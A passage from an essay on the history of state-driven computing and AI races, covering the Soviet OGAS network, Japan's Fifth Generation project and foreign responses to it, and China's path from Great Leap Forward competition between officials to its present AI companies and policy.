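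The scare may have helped American computing anyway. Herbert Simon, who served on a panel that reviewed the threat, recalled that its members told the White House the CIA's report was "a fairy story". He added that they could have had all the money they wanted for artificial intelligence if they had called the danger real. The Defense Department began funding the field generously in 1963, but Baltic Worlds doesn't establish that fear of the Soviet Union was the reason.

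OGAS reached the Politburo, the Party's highest committee, on 1 October 1970. New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, had promised to support it. But neither attended, and the Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the plan, according to Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*.

Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, led the opposition. His ministry's rival, the Central Statistical Administration, expected to run the network, which would have let it see every other agency's accounts. Garbuzov reportedly warned Kosygin beforehand that the Finance Ministry would obstruct the reform if the statisticians kept control. At the meeting, he is said to have praised a poultry farm where a computer switched the lights on and off to make the hens lay, and to have suggested starting with something similarly modest.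 The following spring, the Party endorsed more computer systems for individual factories and ministries but no national network to connect them.

### Competing socialists and cooperating capitalists

Peters (2016) argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that OGAS failed because Soviet institutions competed without rules. He writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists," since the United States built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with state money and cooperation between researchers.

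In the mid-1960s, a group of economists asked to share a computer network that the Soviet Defence Ministry was building for itself. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for and the economists got none, and that "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The few organisations that had computers guarded them. Officials also had reason to fear that a network would make their jobs unnecessary or let somebody check their figures.

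American computing was less cooperative than the slogan suggests. Paul Baran designed a network for the US Air Force in the early 1960s, but the telephone company AT&T insisted it wouldn't work. Baran withdrew the proposal when the Pentagon was about to give it to an agency he thought would botch it. ARPANET succeeded a few years later partly because one Pentagon office had paid for most of the computers involved, so researchers who didn't want to share their machines could hardly refuse.

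ARPANET also had a much narrower aim than OGAS. It let a few research groups use one another's computers, whereas OGAS was supposed to reform an entire economy. The American system therefore looks better at building networks partly because it attempted an easier one. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* adds that the rigid hierarchy of OGAS was almost the opposite of the flexible design that Western engineers were developing. Furtherfield, in a hostile review, calls Peters's thesis "specious" and complains that the book contains too little about how the Soviet networks worked.

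Rocketry is a bigger problem for Peters's argument. Its chief designers fought just as bitterly as the ministries did, and they still put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. One reason may be that a bureau could build a rocket without its rivals' permission, even if they could slow it down, while a national network needed the consent of every organisation it would connect. The Finance Ministry wanted to keep the statisticians from controlling a network, rather than to build a better one first. Rivals race when each can go ahead without the others' agreement, and otherwise are more likely to reach a stalemate.

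Peters doesn't think the failure was inevitable. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he told Stephen Hutchings that the unsettled state of Soviet institutions explains both why they didn't build a network and why they could have. If Brezhnev and Kosygin had attended the 1970 meeting, they might have overruled Garbuzov. But the network would also have needed many more computers, and years of support against officials who could delay decisions that went against them.

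### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers could, however, compete in computing when the military wanted a particular result and paid for it. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes pressure on Soviet scientists to "overtake and surpass" the West, especially in fields related to defence. In March 1961, a Soviet interceptor destroyed the warhead of a ballistic missile in flight, which no other country had done. A team under Sergei Lebedev, the leading Soviet computer designer, developed the M-40 computer that guided the interceptor.

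Civilian users had to choose among computers from competing ministries, and most of these machines could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of small and large computers that ran the same software. In the late 1960s, the Soviet government and its allies in Eastern Europe decided to copy it. Lebedev and Glushkov objected, preferring to work with the British company ICL. The first copies appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

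The decision was reasonable if the aim was to get useful software quickly. Soviet physicists had also copied an American design for their first atomic bomb, but Stalin wanted that bomb to end the American monopoly as soon as possible. Copying a computer family that had been on sale for years meant accepting a place behind IBM, which a government racing for the lead in civilian computing would not have done.

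### Why factories avoided new products

Joseph Berliner, an American economist, explained much of this weakness in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). A factory manager received a bonus for meeting the plan's production target. New equipment interrupted production and might not work, so the manager could lose the bonus by installing it. If it did work, the planners would raise the target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

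Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 30% of salary in any quarter when the factory meets its target of 100 machines, plus 1% for every extra machine. A refit keeps the factory below target for two quarters, which costs the manager 60 points of bonus. The factory then makes 120 machines a quarter, which adds 20 points to each quarter's bonus. If the planners raise the target to 120 after two of these quarters, the manager has regained only 40 points and ends up 20 behind. If they had left the target at 100, the manager would have recovered the loss after three quarters and gained 20 points in every quarter after that.

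New products were even less attractive to managers than new equipment. Officials set prices mainly by cost, so a much better product might earn the factory hardly any more than an old one. Suppliers might not deliver the unfamiliar parts it required. Managers also did not risk bankruptcy if a competitor made something better. *Invention Is Not The Same As Innovation* (2013) emphasises that managers met their innovation targets with small, safe changes to production because no new firm could threaten them. Berliner called this missing threat the "invisible foot", a companion to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

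Determined people could sometimes get around these incentives, as Glushkov did. In June 1959 he proposed a general-purpose computer for controlling industrial processes, which became the Dnepr. Most specialists opposed it, and the national plan had no computer factory for Ukraine. Glushkov went to Party officials he knew, and they found him a factory. His team also connected an existing computer to several plants by telegraph and used it to advise the operators. This raised productivity in a steelworks by at least 10% and output at a soda plant by 4%, and plant directors began requesting the Dnepr before it had been built.

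The factory's director broke the rules by starting to make ten Dneprs before the state commission had approved the design. The computer was ready in July 1961, and by Glushkov's account a similar American machine had gone into production only a month earlier. He was proud that the Dnepr stayed in production for ten years, about twice as long as usual. But a computer could also stay in production that long because nobody was under pressure to replace it.

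In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai compares capitalism and socialism by listing major innovations and where they came from. He concludes that capitalism produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, while socialism produced new military products at most. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the capitalist world was richer and many of its inventions, including the internet, began with government money. Soft contact lenses are also a partial exception, since the chemist Otto Wichterle made them in socialist Czechoslovakia in 1961. But they still support Kornai's broader argument, because an American company, not the planned economy, brought them to a mass market.

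### Which kind of technology AGI would have been

Soviet leaders hurried to develop technologies they thought would bring military strength or prestige, but seldom those that would only make civilian life or production more efficient. This counts against the market claim, because the space race was between two state programmes and Soviet designers took serious risks to win it. It also limits the rivalry claim, because the Soviet Union and the United States were rivals throughout this period and both could build computers, yet Soviet leaders did not treat a national computer network as something they had to have first.

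An AGI could have military value and also do the work of planners and managers. OGAS is some evidence for Garrison Lovely's view that governments would pursue AGI less aggressively than firms. Soviet officials gave up a possible gain in efficiency partly because OGAS threatened their positions, and an AGI would have threatened far more of them. But if the generals had wanted an AGI for missile defence or code-breaking, the Finance Ministry probably could not have stopped it.

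No Soviet government ever had to decide whether to race for AGI, so we can only guess what one would have done. The leadership might have ignored AGI until another country demonstrated it, as it largely ignored the atomic bomb until Hiroshima, and then ordered a crash programme. Catching up would probably have been harder than it was with the bomb, because the Soviet Union lacked computers and good electronics, and no single stolen design could have supplied them. Today's AI companies train their models on chips descended from those in video-game machines, using text that millions of people put online. Both the chips and the text came largely from the kind of civilian market that the Soviet economy did not have. A world of planned economies might therefore have raced just as hard for AGI once it seemed possible, but it might have taken decades longer to reach that point.

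## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the state AI programmes it prompted

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. By the end of 1985, the United States, Britain, the European Community and the Soviet Union had all started programmes at least partly in response. These governments had very different ideas about how to run an economy, but each hurried into AI research because it thought a rival was ahead. Most of the programmes wound down within a decade, without any agreement to stop.

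### A computer built for logic

MITI had spent decades helping Japanese firms catch up with Western ones, and with the Fifth Generation project it wanted to get ahead of them. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors, and the fifth was meant to work in a new way. MITI also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan lived off foreign ideas, so it planned original research and promised to share the results with scientists abroad.

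The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers questions by proving the answers from them. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Cara's father, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can then infer that Ann is Cara's grandparent. A typical workstation of the time could make about 100,000 such inferences per second. MITI wanted between 100 million and a billion, and hoped to get there by having many processors work on different parts of a proof at once. It expected a machine this fast to learn, and to handle speech, text and pictures.

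In April 1982, the government set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, or ICOT, to run the project. Eight competing electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba, gave money to establish it. The companies, the telephone monopoly and a state laboratory lent it 42 researchers, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985). ICOT put the rivals' engineers in one building, whereas in most earlier national projects each company had done its share of the work in its own laboratory.

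MITI couldn't simply give companies orders. In the 1970s, it tried and failed to combine Japan's car makers into three groups. But foreigners had good reason to take its computer plans seriously. From 1976, the government and industry spent $350 million on a joint project to improve memory chips, and Japanese firms were soon among the world's leading producers.

### Britain, the United States and Europe respond

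Japan presented its plans at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and invited other countries to discuss taking part. The British delegates came home alarmed by the scale of the project. Britain was also reacting partly to competition that had not yet begun, because the delegates expected American companies to respond and thought this might hurt British firms at least as much as the Japanese project itself.

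In July 1982, the industry minister John Butcher told Parliament that he had appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to advise on fifth-generation technology, a term he noted was "coined in Japan" (Hansard, 1982). The government accepted most of the committee's advice the following April. The Alvey Programme was to cost £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it public money. The official statement Lord Trefgarne read to the House of Lords referred only to "the increasing threat of overseas competition". When peers questioned him, he said that "the Japanese are making a major national initiative" and that individual companies could not be expected to answer it alone (Hansard, 1983).

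Margaret Thatcher's government usually preferred to leave industry to look after itself, and an opposition peer, Lord Bruce, congratulated it on its conversion to public funding. The conversion was limited, since departments had to find the money in their existing budgets and ministers rejected the committee's recommendation to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. They thought companies would take the work more seriously if they paid half.

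American companies formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In October 1983, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published its own plan, *Strategic Computing*, which proposed spending about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million by 1986. The money would pay for a self-driving vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and a system to help command a group of warships.

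The plan's executive summary says that intelligent machines would help American forces hold off larger armies and would strengthen the economy. It does not mention Japan, but the plan's subtitle, *New-Generation Computing Technology*, closely resembles the name of the Japanese institute. The New York Times later reported, in an article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the Pentagon had acted partly to meet the Japanese challenge. Japan was a military ally, so its computers gave the Pentagon little reason to build robot vehicles. The Soviet Union was the military rival, but by then American intelligence no longer feared Soviet computing, and the CIA gave *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) the subtitle "Little Prospect for Catching Up".

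The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, was the largest, at about $1.3 billion over five years, with companies paying half. In 1975 Europe sold more information technology abroad than it bought, but by 1982 it had a deficit of about $10 billion in that trade. Eight out of ten personal computers sold in Europe came from the United States, and nine out of ten video recorders came from Japan. The European Commission therefore proposed ESPRIT with both rivals in mind, hoping to protect Europe's political independence as well as its industry. Member governments were less worried, and in early 1984 they held up the programme while they argued about farming and the Community's budget.

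### The Soviet response

The Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology wanted to know "how serious a threat was hidden in the Japanese project", as Marchuk (2011) recalls in *The START Project*. It assembled scientists who worked in isolation for a month and wrote a secret report. The report contained little about Japan, and in it the scientists recommended a different approach, based on computers and software that were easier to use.

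In March 1985, the committee and the Academy of Sciences created START, a temporary team with three years to develop and test "the elements of the fifth-generation computer concept". START had 200 to 300 people, mainly in Novosibirsk, Moscow and Tallinn. University students in Novosibirsk had already designed one of its main computers, the Kronos. The United States banned the sale of modern computers to the Soviet Union, so START bought Australian ones to write its programs on.

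Marchuk, the deputy leader, describes the committee's request as "a unique chance". The Academy's scientists had helped build the first Soviet computers but had since lost most of that work to industry, and a Japanese threat gave them a way back into it. British companies, which had asked for the Alvey committee, had a similar interest because they stood to receive much of the money. In both the market economy and the planned one, the people who warned about Japan, or assessed the warning, were often the people who would get the research funds.

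### What the rivals knew

Outsiders could easily find out what ICOT was doing without espionage. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro invented a new logic language while visiting in 1982, and the institute changed the direction of its research as a result. A British team also visited, and ICOT's managers made a return visit to Britain in October 1985, according to Hansard (1985).

Politicians and journalists had an inflated picture of the project. Creative Computing (1984), a popular American magazine, said the Japanese planned to use the accumulated knowledge of civilisation to gain a leading role in world trade. When a peer asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne said he had "no reliable figures" beyond those in the Alvey report. Bruce said it was well known that the Japanese had paid the full cost of their basic research in this field for years. The Office of Technology Assessment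 pointed out that Japanese industry had always invested more in research than the government had. But the Office's report also counted two new supercomputers from Fujitsu and Hitachi as a major step towards the fifth generation, even though it listed a government project for high-speed computers separately.

The biggest error was in the estimate of the project's budget. The Office of Technology Assessment put ICOT's planned budget for the first five years at $450 million, or about ¥104 billion at the exchange rate it used. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) puts the cost of the whole decade at ¥54 billion. Japan spent about a quarter as much per year as the Office had led Congress to expect. Ishikawa converts the total to $417 million, less than a third of what IBM alone spent on research in 1982.

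This exaggeration probably helped the programmes get approval, but more accurate figures might not have stopped them. British and European officials had watched Japan take over the market for video recorders and much of the market for memory chips, and they feared a repeat. Their most important mistake was to think the Japanese approach would work, and MITI made the same mistake even though it had full access to the facts.

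Good information did not lead to cooperation either. Lord Avebury, a Liberal peer, suggested that Britain work with Japan on specific projects, and Trefgarne replied that the government did not rule this out but had no such plans. Yet Britain's largest computer company, ICL, had already agreed in 1982 to buy advanced chips from Fujitsu, one of ICOT's founders. Enmity, as the 2013 race model uses the term, was fairly low, because Britain might lose an industry to Japan but did not face a military threat from it.

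### How the race lapsed

By 1992 ICOT had built several working parallel computers, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from using many processors at once.

In ordinary logic programming, a computer that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another route. This is hard to organise when many processors are working at once, so ICOT's language made each process choose one route and abandon the others. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but they could miss answers that followed from their own facts and rules, which removed much of the reason for using logic.

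ICOT needed years to design and build each specialised machine, while the processors in ordinary workstations kept getting faster and cheaper. Companies could soon buy general-purpose computers that outperformed ICOT's. In his *Report* on the project (1992), Shapiro noted that some reviewers thought investing so much in hardware had been a mistake, and that most agreed the software had less influence because it ran only on ICOT's own machines.

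In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led it, said people had called the project "too reckless" at the start and now criticised it for falling short. Shapiro describes the final review as "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, with one logic programmer after another urging them to keep ICOT open. These reviewers had built their careers on the same ideas, so their praise is weak evidence of success. MITI allowed one more year to finish the work and moved on to another computing project.

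By then, other governments had lost interest or were losing it. Britain gradually cut the scope and funding of its programme from 1988, according to the reference entry *Alvey Programme*. The Pentagon spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years, but Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, call their chapter on its end "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". Even the programme's veterans disagreed about what its goals had been. The Soviet START project finished on schedule in 1988, having produced a four-processor computer and a workstation. Its members hoped to put the Kronos into aircraft and spacecraft, but the Soviet economy collapsed before industry could use most of their work. The team did help establish a computing institute in Siberia in 1990 (Krayneva, 2023).

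Britain began cutting its programme while the Japanese project still had about four years to run, so it was not waiting for Japan to stop. Each government could make cuts alone because it no longer expected to lose much if a rival carried on, unlike a player in a trust dilemma.

### A race over a plan

These programmes only partly support the rivalry claim. Several governments clearly sped up AI research in response to news of a foreign project, within about four years of the Tokyo conference. But Britain and the European Community were mainly afraid of losing sales and jobs to foreign companies, so a defender of the market claim could reasonably describe their programmes as publicly funded commercial competition. That description fits Strategic Computing less well, because its first customers were the armed forces.

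START is the best evidence against the claim that the AI race is a product of market capitalism, since the Soviet Union had no comparable export industry to protect. However, it was a small project that responded to a capitalist country's programme, and its scientists chose their own design rather than trying to build the same machine before Japan did. Soviet officials treated it more as a precaution than as an urgent race like Stalin's atomic bomb programme after Hiroshima.

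The Japanese, British, American and European programmes together cost about $3 billion. Even after inflation, that is less than a tenth of what OpenAI raised in a single funding round in March 2026. The atomic bomb and Sputnik had shown rivals a finished technology, whereas ICOT had only announced a plan. When the plan disappointed, rivals had nothing left to catch up with. The case therefore shows that an AI race can end without a treaty, but not that one would end if the technology worked.

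It also shows little about whether competition makes developers careless, because the machines of the 1980s were too limited to be very dangerous. DARPA did expect that defence against nuclear missiles would require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, since people could not react fast enough. It acknowledged that commanders were worried about how autonomous weapons would behave as a crisis turned into a war, but presented this as a reason to build more capable computers.

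The project's longest-lasting effect may have been on how researchers worked together. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact with one another before the project. Governments copied Japan's way of organising research, so rival companies began sharing laboratories and results to compete with Japan.

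## China: from the Great Leap Forward to today's AI companies

China's leaders also responded to the technology programmes that rich countries announced in the 1980s. By then, Chinese officials had long competed with one another. In the late 1950s, after the state had banned private trade in grain, their efforts to outdo their neighbours helped cause a famine that killed at least 16 million people. Today China has private AI companies with shareholders and customers, but the Communist Party can overrule any of them.

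### Competing harvest claims

In November 1957, Mao Zedong declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. He was answering Nikita Khrushchev, who had claimed that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in the same time. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was Mao's attempt to industrialise at that speed. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete for the fastest growth. Mao promoted enthusiasts such as Ke Qingshi, while cautious leaders such as Pan Fusheng of Henan lost their posts.

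Officials called a record harvest a "sputnik", after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare, roughly twice what British farms average today. By the end of the month, officials in Hebei claimed 38 tonnes. In September, Guangdong claimed about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, or 45 kilograms from every square metre. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that exaggerated their total grain output that year, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

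These claims did harm because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. Suppose a province harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes a quarter of whatever the province reports. If the province reports honestly, it keeps 75 tonnes. If it doubles the figure, as Sichuan did, it keeps 50, and if it exaggerates as much as Shandong did, it owes the state its entire crop. Actual deliveries rose much less than the claims, but they still rose 10% in 1959 while the harvest was falling. Mao and his colleagues, worried that they had too much grain, cut the area sown by about a tenth and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. More than ten million people died of hunger in 1960 alone.

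Fan and colleagues think that the central government didn't realise how bad the famine was until about 1961. They compared how much grain Beijing chose to take out of each province with how much provincial officials chose to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959, the officials were selling more back in the provinces where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start taking less from those provinces until 1961. So the officials seem to have known what they were hiding. The evidence about Beijing is more ambiguous, because leaders who knew about the deaths but cared more about exports and the cities would have moved the grain the same way.

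The contest among officials during the Great Leap Forward had no firms, prices or investors, but an honest official still looked worse than neighbours who exaggerated, much as a careful company falls behind when its competitors skip safety tests. However, the officials were competing for the approval of Mao, who had set up the contest and could have called it off, while rival states have no one above them who could end a race between them.

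### How much did ambition matter?

Officials could have exaggerated because they believed in the Leap, feared punishment or wanted promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to isolate the desire for promotion. The Party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members, who gained a great deal of status and privilege if they became full members. Full members could usually rise no further, because the Politburo admitted hardly anyone who had not fought alongside its founders before 1949 (see the 2011 blog post *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine*). If ambition mattered, provinces run by alternates should have handed over more grain than those run by full members.

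Kung and Chen found that, after adjusting for local conditions and differences between leaders, excess procurement was about 3% higher in provinces run by alternates, and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per thousand. In a province of 30 million people, that would be about 33,000 additional deaths a year. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

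Those estimates are now in serious doubt. In 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published them, issued an expression of concern. Its editors warned that the article may contain errors in how it describes the statistical models and compiles the indicators, and that these would make the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

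The idea may still be right. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, who should have been similar in most other ways. The gap in grain procurement between these two groups was three times the average gap between all alternates and all full members. But Kung also co-wrote the original study, and the journal's editors referred readers to a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao.

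The evidence that pressure from above was deadly is better. Starting in 1958, the central government gave most counties a target for grain yields that depended on their location, so similar counties on either side of a line could have different targets. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) used these differences to estimate the effect of a higher target. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between counties, raised the death rate in 1960 by 18 per thousand. This is much larger than Kung and Chen's estimate, though the two are not directly comparable. An official with an impossible target might exaggerate to avoid Pan's fate rather than to beat anyone. The famine therefore shows that competition can be disastrous without a market, but not how much of the disaster was due to competition and how much to Mao's orders.

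### Catching up by decree

China's weapons scientists competed mainly with foreigners. Mao and other Party leaders decided to build nuclear weapons on 15 January 1955. In *"Two Bombs, One Satellite"* (2019), Du Xiangwan, a physicist who worked on the weapons, describes this as a reluctant response to American nuclear threats during and after the Korean War. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. By Du's count, China took 32 months to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took 75 and France 102.

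For several decades after catching up, China did not try to match the superpowers' arsenals. It carried out 45 nuclear tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,030 by the United States. It could hardly have afforded to match them in the 1960s, but it also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country with that policy needs only enough of them to retaliate. Its leaders apparently thought that getting the bomb mattered much more than going from a few bombs to thousands.

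The next big push began on 3 March 1986, when four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader. The United States had announced its "Star Wars" missile defence plan, Europe had started a research programme called Eureka, and Japan had a ten-year science policy. The scientists argued that China could not buy the most important technologies from abroad, and that if it started late it might never recover. Deng replied two days later that the matter needed a quick decision, as Liu Zhaohui (2019) recounts in *The 863 Programme*. The resulting 863 Programme was named after the year and month of the letter.

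The 863 Program covered seven fields, including information technology, biotechnology, space and lasers. When officials asked Wang Ganchang how much money it would need, he hesitantly suggested 200 million yuan a year. According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), the leadership approved a total of 10 billion yuan, at a time when the whole government spent only about 200 billion a year. The government expected the work to last about 15 years, so this came to about 670 million yuan a year, more than three times what Wang had suggested.

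Like the British and Soviet programmes of the 1980s, China's 863 Programme sped up research in direct response to news from abroad. In all three countries, scientists who recommended the spending stood to receive some of the money. But according to its title, the letter recommending the Chinese programme proposed only to follow the world's strategic technologies. China's Ministry of Science and Technology described a change of aim after 2001, from keeping up with the leaders to "leap-frog" development in selected fields. Until then, China was trying to narrow a gap, which a country can do without expecting to come first.

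Some of the people involved did see it as a kind of war. In 1987 Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme, told colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare", as Feigenbaum (2003) recounts in *China's Techno-Warriors*. Deng instructed that military and civilian work be combined, with priority given to the civilian side. Du, who led the programme's laser experts, says its managers combined competition suited to a market economy with state-directed cooperation. The programme ran until 2016, when a new national research plan replaced it.

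### Promotion and investment

After Mao's death, local officials competed over factories rather than harvests. The Party in Beijing controlled the most important promotions, but local governments controlled land and permits, and could offer investors cheap sites and tax breaks. Many economists came to see this as a tournament in which the official whose local economy grew fastest won promotion. The best-known evidence is *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which studied the top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

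Su and Tao reject this account in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024). Tao and colleagues had already failed in 2010 to reproduce Li and Zhou's result after correcting errors in the data. The Party's formal assessments cover five areas, only one of which is work achievement, and have no official link to promotion. Su and Tao also studied provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020, using changes at the top of the Party to compare the same official's prospects with and without a powerful patron. Having worked closely with a central leader improved an official's chances of promotion, but economic growth did not.

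Ran Tao also co-wrote the critique of Kung and Chen, so the challenges to two of the most influential findings about competition between Chinese officials come partly from the same researcher. Other studies find that both results and connections matter, and Su and Tao suggest that the answer may vary with the period and the officials' rank. Their own evidence covers only the provincial level.

Local governments have reasons to compete for investment even if officials aren't promoted for growth, because a new company brings jobs and tax revenue to the city that attracts it. When AI became fashionable, cities offered start-ups office space, money and vouchers for computing time. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His question suggests that the central government was having trouble restraining this competition,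 rather than ordering it.

### The price war

China's language-model companies began to hurry after the success of ChatGPT, an American competitor's product. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, using recorded demonstrations instead of live ones. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that China had 238 large language models by October of that year. Chinese commentators called this the "war of a hundred models". Li called it a huge waste of resources, though he may simply have wanted fewer competitors.

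The price war started in May 2024, when DeepSeek, a small laboratory owned by the founder of a hedge fund, offered a new model for 1 yuan per million input tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Within about two weeks, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was charging 0.8 yuan for one of its models, Alibaba had cut the price of one of its own from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu had made two of its models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that its price was slightly above cost and that it had not meant to provoke anyone.

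Chinese people call this sort of contest *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning competition in which everyone tries harder and nobody gets ahead. Anthropologists first used the term for farming societies that put more and more work into the same land with little gain per person. The Politburo warned against "involutionary" competition in July 2024, and a law that took effect in October 2025 forbids online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. The campaign has mainly targeted industries such as solar panels, cars and food delivery, and it has not stopped companies from entering the AI business. In 2026, the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game developer miHoYo were all building language models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

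A price war shows that Party control has not replaced commercial rivalry, and that local support for companies can make the rivalry worse by keeping weak ones in business. But a price war is not necessarily a race to build better AI, and it can even slow research by using up the money that would have paid for it.

The government has been more willing to slow companies down over what their models write. Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public until the end of August 2023, when regulators approved it under new rules on generative AI. Those rules are mainly meant to keep politically unacceptable material from the public, not to prevent a catastrophe. Still, they held back a leading company for five months in the middle of the race.

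### What the government wants from AI

Whether China is racing to build AGI depends partly on whom "China" refers to. In July 2017, two months after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player at a match in Wuzhen, China, the State Council published a national AI plan. The council called AI a new focus of international competition, sought a "first-mover advantage", and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan covered practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals, cities, courts and the armed forces.

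The AI Plus policy of August 2025 is even more practical. In it, the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected AGI to make everything else obsolete would probably not measure its progress this way. Experts cited in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) say China is already ahead in everyday applications, while its best models are close behind American ones.

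In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so the instruction is weak evidence that the Party's leaders had AGI in mind.

Chinese officials deny that they are racing. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown that preserved America's lead, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), an article in the Party-owned Global Times, quotes Guo and a Fudan University scholar who criticizes the "winner-takes-all" approach. It also reports Donald Trump's view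 that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

Diplomats would have good reason to say this whatever their government intended. A country that is behind gains if the one ahead relaxes, and Beijing wants Washington to lift its restrictions on technology. The government sounded much more competitive in 2017, when it was addressing its own officials and had less reason to reassure foreigners. It wanted China to lead the AI industry by 2030, but there is little public evidence that China's leaders believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others.

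### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies are open about wanting AGI. Liang has described it as DeepSeek's goal, and early on he funded the work from his hedge fund's profits, without outside investors to satisfy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025 and promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. By that September, he was talking about superintelligence. Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (June 2026) that Chinese developers were pursuing AI that can improve itself as they tried to close the gap with Anthropic.

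Such statements can be advertising, since an ambitious goal attracts researchers and raises share prices. But Alibaba has also made large investments. In September 2026 it presented what it called the most powerful AI chip in China, along with plans to train a new model and expand its data centres (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). Its three-year budget is still less than half of what OpenAI raised in a single funding round in March 2026.

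In China, mainly private companies talk about superintelligence, while officials talk about factories and hospitals. This difference fits Garrison Lovely's argument that firms pursue AGI more eagerly than states do. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism" for a system of many independent participants under state direction. However, a government can let companies take the lead in public and still intend to use whatever they build. American officials also left AGI to private firms for years.

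### Chips and distillation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. The restrictions make Chinese intentions harder to judge, because a company that wanted to train the largest possible model but couldn't get enough chips would concentrate on small, efficient models and useful applications, as would a company with no interest in AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both their constraints and Beijing's priorities. That is probably right, but nobody can tell how much each contributes while the restrictions last.

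The restrictions may also have made the Chinese government compete harder. American officials wanted to keep a military advantage, and China responded by trying harder to make its own chips, as a state in a security dilemma would. The government had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but the restrictions gave companies such as Alibaba a much stronger reason to build and buy Chinese chips.

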